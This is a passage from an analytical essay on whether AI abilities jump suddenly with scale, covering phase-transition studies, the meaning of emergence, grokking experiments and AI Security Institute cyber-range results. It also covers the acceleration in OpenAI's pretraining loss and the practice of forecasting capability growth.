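Some researchers look for abrupt changes as a single model trains. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters, using five seeds, to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, and regularly generated text from it. Between epochs 230 and 250 (an epoch is normally one pass through the training data), several measures of this text changed together, while the loss curve stayed smooth. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed.

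Hong and Hong argue that so many simultaneous changes can't be an artefact of scoring. But all the measures come from the same generated text, and correct spelling is an all-or-nothing score. The researchers also generated the text by always choosing the most probable next character, so a slight change in the probabilities can change the output completely.

Hong and Hong's main statistical measure also has a simpler explanation. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. This ratio fell from about 1 to well below 1 for correct words and rose from well below 1 to about 1 for incorrect ones, which they interpret as a reorganisation of the model's language. But if each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect words. When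 q rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.8. An increase in correct words is therefore enough to produce the pattern. The experiment also used only one model size, and they leave finite-size scaling to future work.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) provides stronger evidence that a smooth loss curve can hide abrupt changes. Its method, POLCA, tracks the loss on each test token separately and estimates how much of each change in that loss comes from the model's weights moving in a particular direction. The researchers choose directions in which the loss surface curves most strongly, then group tokens whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

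The first test of POLCA used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit position in the answer, but didn't isolate the skill of carrying a 1. In the best of these groups, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA's groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

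Averaging can hide sudden changes during training, just as it can hide sudden failures on individual images. It is less clear whether the hidden changes are sudden gains in *ability*. The ordinary loss on the same tokens often stayed fairly smooth, because movement in other directions also affects it. Kangaslahti and colleagues locate a breakthrough at the point where improvement accelerates most. Every curve has such a point, however gentle, so the calculation gives the breakthrough's timing but not its sharpness. They tested only small models, partly because the method needs frequent snapshots and a lot of computation, and they didn't check whether the changes become sharper as models grow.

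Conversely, gradual changes in many parts can produce a sharp change in the whole. Barez and colleagues describe experiments on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Many heads developed this behaviour gradually, and together they produced a sharp improvement.

### What "emergence" means

The dispute over jumps is partly about what "emergence" means. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object that language model researchers use the word for any sudden or surprising gain. In the study of complex systems, they argue, a property is emergent when a simpler, higher-level description can replace the details below it, which doesn't require an abrupt change. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and density without tracking each molecule.

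They list five features that can support a claim of emergence: new organisation that comes with scale, critical behaviour, compressed internal representations, new basic elements for describing regularities, and generalisation to other tasks. A jump on a benchmark doesn't establish any of these, so researchers have to look inside the network and show that a simpler description accounts for what it does.

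Grokking shows that one of the two meanings can apply without the other. A network that groks memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. A common task is modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock with p hours. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have found the method some of these networks learn, which uses trigonometric identities. This gives a short description of what thousands of weights do together, much as Krakauer and colleagues require. Yet the network builds this method gradually, while its accuracy on new examples is still poor.

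Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, agrees that arguments about scores and loss thresholds miss the central issue, but concludes that the abilities are genuinely emergent. Havlík's main reason is that networks are nonlinear systems whose overall behaviour no one can derive in practice from individual neurons. Havlík cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about one part in ten billion can alter the outcome as much as replacing all the starting weights. This sensitivity helps explain why the random seed affects results, but not why runs form two clusters. Unpredictability alone also doesn't provide the simpler description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

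### Whether anyone has shown narrowing with size

None of the language-model experiments above shows a transition that narrows as the system grows. Such narrowing is hard to test for, partly because model size can't be both the control variable and the system size. When researchers plot an ability against model size, model size is the control variable, like temperature in a magnet. A test for a critical transition then needs some other quantity to correspond to the magnet's size.

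Researchers could test for a critical transition by repeating Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment with longer and longer numbers and measuring the range of model sizes over which the share of successful runs rises from 10% to 90%. In a critical transition, this range would shrink around a fixed point as the numbers got longer, once model size was sensibly rescaled. Researchers would have to define success using a continuous score, because longer answers alone make exact-match curves steeper.

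Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a test in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They trained a small transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, and used the number of hours on the clock, p, as the system's size. The control variable was the fraction of possible sums included in the training data. They kept the network fixed because, in their view, changing its width, depth or parameter count would produce a different kind of system instead of a larger version of the same one.

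They measured how strongly the network's internal activity was concentrated in a few patterns, rather than its accuracy. They first used 13 prime values of p, with 50 seeds for each setting. As p increased, the change from spread-out to concentrated activity became sharper. Curves of a statistic based on the differences between seeds crossed near a training fraction of 0.39. In a second experiment, with six primes from 149 to 397 and more closely spaced fractions, the crossing was at 0.418, and the scatter between crossings fell from 0.057 to 0.019.

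The fluctuations between seeds also grew with p. A power law, which keeps rising, fitted their peak height much better than a curve that levels off. This is real evidence of narrowing with size, and it meets more of the criteria than any of the other studies. It still has gaps:

- The second experiment covers less than a threefold range of p, and Bi and colleagues compared the power law with only one simple alternative.
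- The crossing point moved between the two experiments by more than the scatter in the second, so it may not have settled.
- The researchers couldn't get a reliable collapse of the curves onto one another.
- One statistic suggests a discontinuous transition at the largest sizes, but the results from different seeds don't form two peaks.

The network's fixed capacity would also become a limitation if p grew much larger. Most importantly for the dispute about scale, the experiment doesn't show that an ability appears more sharply in larger models, because it varies only the size of the task and the amount of data.

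A second 2026 study of grokking borrows more of the mathematics of phase transitions but gives weaker evidence on this point. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks with 500 hidden units each on modular addition. Physicists study critical points by merging neighbouring parts of a system into blocks, but hidden units have no positions, so the researchers placed strongly interacting units close together on a line and merged them in pairs. The exponents they calculated agreed with direct estimates to within 1% to 10%. The line is only a rough substitute for real space, since the nearest units interacted just 2.1 times as strongly as the farthest. The researchers treat the terms they borrow from physics as effective descriptions. Merging the units of a trained network also can't replace training networks of different sizes.

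Even the theory is incomplete for language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, lists as an open problem whether finite-size scaling exponents can be proved for attention-based models more complex than those with linear attention. Linear attention is a simplified version of the attention used in ordinary transformers.

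## What noise curves can and cannot show about sudden capability change

The noise experiments do not support either side of the dispute over sudden jumps in language models' abilities. A critical noise level in classifiers is not evidence that abilities can jump at a critical scale, nor does a smooth decline in accuracy suggest that the reported jumps are artefacts of scoring. However, the methods developed for noise curves help in judging two claims from late 2026 about rapid AI progress.

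### From a critical noise level to a critical scale

The inference to real jumps needs two premises:

- A classifier's accuracy has a critical transition as input noise increases.
- Enlarging a language model has the same kind of effect as reducing the noise in a classifier's input.

The claim that accuracy drops sharply as noise increases is unproved for ordinary classifiers. A true threshold exists for data with a deep enough hierarchy, but the narrowing that Seidler and Abel measured in image networks could come partly from their noise scale and the accuracy levels they chose.

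The comparison between noise and scale is the weaker premise. Noise removes information from a trained network's input without changing its weights, whereas a larger language model reads the same question as a smaller one with different trained weights. Removing noise lets a network use skills it already has, but a larher model may have learned a procedure that the smaller one never did, such as carrying a 1 in addition.

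Even a real critical noise level would not imply a jump with network size. In the noise experiments, noise is the control variable and the number of parameters N is the size of the system. Suppose the transition stays at a fixed noise level κc and its width w shrinks as N^(−0.27), the exponent that Seidler and Abel report. If the curve has the shape of a bell curve's tail, accuracy at noise level κ, as a share of the way from chance to its best value, is

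Φ((κc − κ)/w).

If the noise is held fixed just below κc while the network grows, (κc − κ)/w has to increase from 0.25 to 1.28 for accuracy to rise from 60% to 90% of the way up its range. This takes about 400 times as many parameters, so a transition that is sharp as noise changes would look very gradual as network size changes. Above κc, larger networks would do worse.

Training-time noise is a closer analogue of scale because it changes what a network learns. But the averaging law of Tahmassebpur and colleagues predicts that accuracy changes gradually with the amount of training data. If accuracy falls over a tenfold range of surviving signal, it should rise over a hundredfold range of training data.

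### From a smooth decline to an artefact of scoring

The opposite inference starts from the smooth curves seen in most noise experiments. It depends on the assumptions that networks respond just as smoothly to other changes, including scale, and that if they do, only the scoring method could make an ability seem to jump.

The measured curves only partly support the starting point. Many experiments test noise only up to moderate levels or at widely spaced levels, and systems that correct errors repeatedly are an exception even in theory.

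The assumption about other changes fails because a noise curve describes a single set of weights. Two of the addition networks that Zhao and colleagues trained were the same size but had different random seeds, and only one learned to add 40-digit numbers. If we added noise to the inputs of both, their scores might fall smoothly, but those curves would not explain the large gap in their noise-free scores, which arose during training. A jump in capability with scale is also a difference between sets of weights, so smooth noise curves can't rule it out.

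Even without a sudden change in ability, a curve can look abrupt because of the scoring, because the model sizes are far apart, because larger models trained on more data, or because one lucky run followed an unlucky one.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues could test the same trained networks at 81 noise levels, while Du and colleagues, studying language models, had three model sizes, each of which had to be trained on trillions of tokens. Noise experiments can therefore measure the shape of a curve much more precisely, but the horizontal axis shows input noise, which is the wrong variable for studying sudden changes in capability.

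### What carries over

The tests for sharpness work with any control variable. Task length is a convenient one for language models because an evaluator can vary it on a single trained model, much as a vision researcher varies noise. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, such as 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long people need to do the task. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons shows how gradually success falls as tasks get longer.

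The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that both horizons for hacking tasks were doubling every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Equal growth rates keep the ratio between the horizons constant, so by these estimates the curve moved towards longer tasks as models improved but did not become steeper on a logarithmic axis.

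The effects of scoring carry over as well, and they matter more for long tasks, where one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result.

Repeated correction is a possible mechanism for a real threshold in such tasks. Suppose that at each step an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) repairs each existing mistake with probability r, while each mistake causes b new ones on average because later work builds on it. Starting from one mistake, the expected number after L steps is

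(1 + b − r)^L.

| Steps | Repair slightly ahead (b − r = −0.05) | Repair slightly behind (b − r = +0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 mistakes | 2.7 mistakes |
| 100 | 0.006 mistakes | about 130 mistakes |

The threshold stays at b = r for tasks of any length, but the change around it gets steeper as tasks get longer. A small improvement in finding mistakes could therefore turn an agent that fails most long tasks into one that finishes them. Without repair, the reliability needed at each step keeps rising as tasks get longer. Evaluators could look for this difference by measuring success at several task lengths.

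The mechanism is unproved for language models. It works only if the agent can detect its mistakes, and an agent may overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make. Researchers also can't tell from success rates alone how often an agent repaired an error.

### A cyber test with a pass or a fail

The AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks. Its hardest is called Zero Energy. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, after an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run.

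Chance alone can't explain this difference. Eleven successes in eleven runs imply a true success rate above 76%, at 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve attempts, its true rate is probably below 22%.

But these limits still allow for a moderate change in the underlying skill. In a hypothetical task with 30 independent steps, raising the success rate of each step from 95.1% to 99.1% raises the overall success rate from 22% to 76%. The actual improvement may have been much larger. The headline scores count only complete solutions, so they don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed near the start or near the end.

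The Last Ones, an earlier range, shows how much partial scores can add. It simulates an attack with 32 steps, which the AI Security Institute estimates would take people 20 hours. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. It would score zero if only complete solutions counted, even though it completed half the steps on average.

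The averages also don't show the split between complete and failed runs. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18, only slightly further than Opus 4.6's average run. Most of the gain came from the three complete runs. This resembles the clusters of successful and failed training runs that Zhao and colleagues found, except that here the variation is between attempts by one trained model. Even a partial score should therefore be reported with its distribution, since an average of 22 could also mean that every run stopped at step 22.

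Step counts may be harder to define for Zero Energy, because the institute did not build a route through it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides some of the missing detail by comparing the same models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on two other tests. FrontierCyber tests models on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. CyScenarioBench requires them to complete entire attacks and recover from failures.

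| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks like a complete transformation on Zero Energy, a doubling on the medium challenges and no progress on the elite ones. A single pass-or-fail test can show a change only if its difficulty lies between the abilities of the two models. A collection of tests of varying difficulty produces a more gradual curve, just as averaging over images with different noise thresholds does. On this broader evidence, Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, but Sol was already fairly capable.

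Limits on time and computation can also turn a gradual improvement into a change from fail to pass. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. A 30-hour limit would have cut off more than half of the older model's successful runs but let at least half of the newer model's finish. Thesis9 reports that the AI Security Institute acknowledges GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A summary of other research by the institute states that allowing more computation changes both the measured ability and how fast the most advanced models seem to improve.

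The comparison can't identify a critical scale either. OpenAI's Sol models are a cheaper line than its Astra models, so the three systems aren't three sizes of one design. Each is also a single trained model, so twelve attempts show how reliably that model performs, but not whether training it again with another seed would give the same result.

A setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, which made the range easier. The error affects how difficult the range is more than how the models compare. Thesis9 adds that the institute can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Without a difficulty scale, nobody can measure a transition width across the two ranges.

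The result is still just as important in practice, because a network's owner cares whether an attacker takes it over, and the all-or-nothing score measures that. The ability to take over a network changed rapidly between models, but the scores can't show whether the underlying skill changed just as abruptly.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the second claim, which concerns pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should adopt it as a shared measure of progress. To calculate this measure, called *log-perplexity*, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each actual next token, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

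METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year before then and 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

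| Period | Fall in loss per year | Rise in the typical probability of a token | Rise for a whole 20-token passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 2% per year | 1.6-fold per year |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 17% per year | 23-fold per year |

The last two columns follow from the definition of log-perplexity, with "typical" meaning the geometric mean. They show how a score that requires a whole passage to be right would magnify the change, but the bend is already present in the continuous measure.

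A faster fall in the loss is surprising under ordinary scaling laws. If the loss approaches a floor as a power of training computation, and computation grows by a constant factor each year, the loss falls by less each year. It would fall faster only with faster growth in computation, better training methods or better data.

Still, the bend is not a critical transition. The horizontal axis is the release date, and a company decides when to scale up its training, so a sudden increase in spending would bend the curve even if the loss depended smoothly on computation. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training computation, which would test this explanation.

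The fit also assumes a single sharp bend. The second line covers only about nine months, which is too short to distinguish a bend from gradual acceleration. According to the fit, the loss fell by less than 0.1 between 2022 and early 2026 and by about 0.12 in those nine months. One of OpenAI's internal models appears on the plot, but Cotra and colleagues left it out of the fit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the internal model's loss is lower still, so the fall had not stopped with the latest released model.

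The slow period may partly reflect OpenAI's choice of models. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's loss was little better than that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, because progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that by early 2025 had already reached about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. A line through the lowest loss reached by each date would therefore start to fall earlier and bend less sharply in 2026.

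In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) attributes the bend to a backlog of research. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research progress at once. As evidence, gw cites the company's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. gw thinks METR should have included the backlog as the default explanation against which to test others.

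If gw's backlog explanation is right, the fall in loss should slow towards its average rate since GPT-3.5 once OpenAI has used up the backlog. That average is about 0.045 per year, twice the early rate and less than a third of the recent one. If the recent rate lasts for several more generations of models, a backlog becomes a poor explanation.

Some of the bend could also come from measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The newer method has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. Without a correction, this would hide some progress during the slow period and exaggerate the later acceleration. The test set of code was also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz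 considers this possible but unlikely.

Changes in training data are another complication. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (September 2026), Patel and Han compared model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They did not rank the resulting models by their loss on a fixed text, because the models had trained on different data. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead and found that better data had improved efficiency 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better model designs. In OpenAI's case, a model that trains on more code should predict the company's code better, even if it hasn't improved as much at other things.

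### What a lower loss implies for particular abilities

The sevenfold figure can't be converted into a rate of progress in abilities, because the two have no common unit. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that, in another METR analysis, Anthropic's scores on a capability index had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025. That analysis covered a different company, start date and scale, so the two figures are compatible.

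Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models departs from its earlier trend, while two capability indices, ECI and MCI, stay on theirs. METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example when reasoning at length before answering. They presented this as a hypothesis in a note that was reviewed less than METR's usual reports.

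Abilities can also improve without any fall in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The curves of Du and colleagues, on which models of different sizes perform alike at the same loss, therefore can't be applied directly to finished models.

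If some abilities begin to improve at a particular loss, a faster fall in loss brings them closer together in time. A model family 0.05 above such a threshold would take more than two years to reach it at the old rate, but about four months at the new one. Several abilities could then appear within a year and look like a sudden burst, even though each ability's relation to loss had not changed. Predicting them would require knowing the thresholds in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss.

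This uncertainty affects policy. According to Kaplan, Pachocki suggests that AI companies adopt shared limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 would have counted as nearly equal under a limit based on loss alone.

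### What forecasters can do

Recent forecasts of task length have been fairly accurate, though they have tended to predict slower growth than occurred. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares several models from 2025 with METR's prediction that the length of task AI can complete would double every seven months. The models reached the predicted lengths one to three months early, which means they handled tasks about 10% to 35% longer than METR's trend implied. That error is small compared with the growth in task length, from 36 seconds with GPT-3.5 to more than two hours.

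Cyber forecasts needed larger corrections. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months. That change raises the predicted increase over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Help Net Security reports that newer models then surpassed the earlier projections as well. A smooth curve is useful for prediction only while its rate stays the same, so forecasters should check regularly whether it has changed.

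Researchers should also compare several explanations of the data before announcing a change. Epoch AI, a research group, looked for acceleration in four measures of ability and found none in one of them, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. A single straight line fitted those results best. The group suggests that the benchmark, which allows only five attempts and no external tools, differs from the tasks that recent reinforcement learning has targeted. Acceleration in one measure may therefore not appear in others.

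An accurate forecast of benchmark results can still be a poor forecast of useful work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths projected from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real work differs from benchmark tasks in many ways, so these gaps don't show that the benchmark measurements were wrong, but they do show how poorly benchmark results can predict performance on real work. A METR update in November 2026 showed a similar gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving on tasks with automatically checkable answers, but when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

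Forecasters therefore need to predict the score that matters as well as the smooth measure that stands in for it. Suppose successive versions of a model complete each step of a 30-step task 90%, 93% and 95% of the time, and a forecaster expects 97% from the next. If the steps are independent, the success rate for the whole task rises from 4% to 11% to 21%, with 40% predicted for the next version. But if the forecast for each step is off by up to one percentage point, the whole-task rate could be anywhere from 29% to 55%. A forecast for the whole task should include this range. Records of past attempts can show whether the steps are independent.

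Partial scores are most useful when evaluators publish them for every attempt. On The Last Ones, separate figures for complete and failed runs would show whether a new model gets further on average or only finishes more often. Ten attempts are too few to detect small differences reliably. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed six runs, compared with the original's three. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of at least three would still occur about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. The original had failed to complete it, so this is further evidence of progress.

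More attempts can't replace repeated training runs. Training a frontier model many times would be far too expensive, but researchers can repeat runs at smaller sizes, as Patel and Han did to reduce noise in their benchmark results. If small models trained with different seeds fall into two groups, a forecast for a large model should give a probability for each outcome instead of a single expected score.

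A cheaper option is to test closely spaced checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. A company could run the same graded tests on each checkpoint, with the same limits on time and tokens, and record its prediction for the next one before testing it. This would produce many more points on the curve than comparing released models, and would show how often the predictions were right. The final model would still need its own tests after reinforcement learning.
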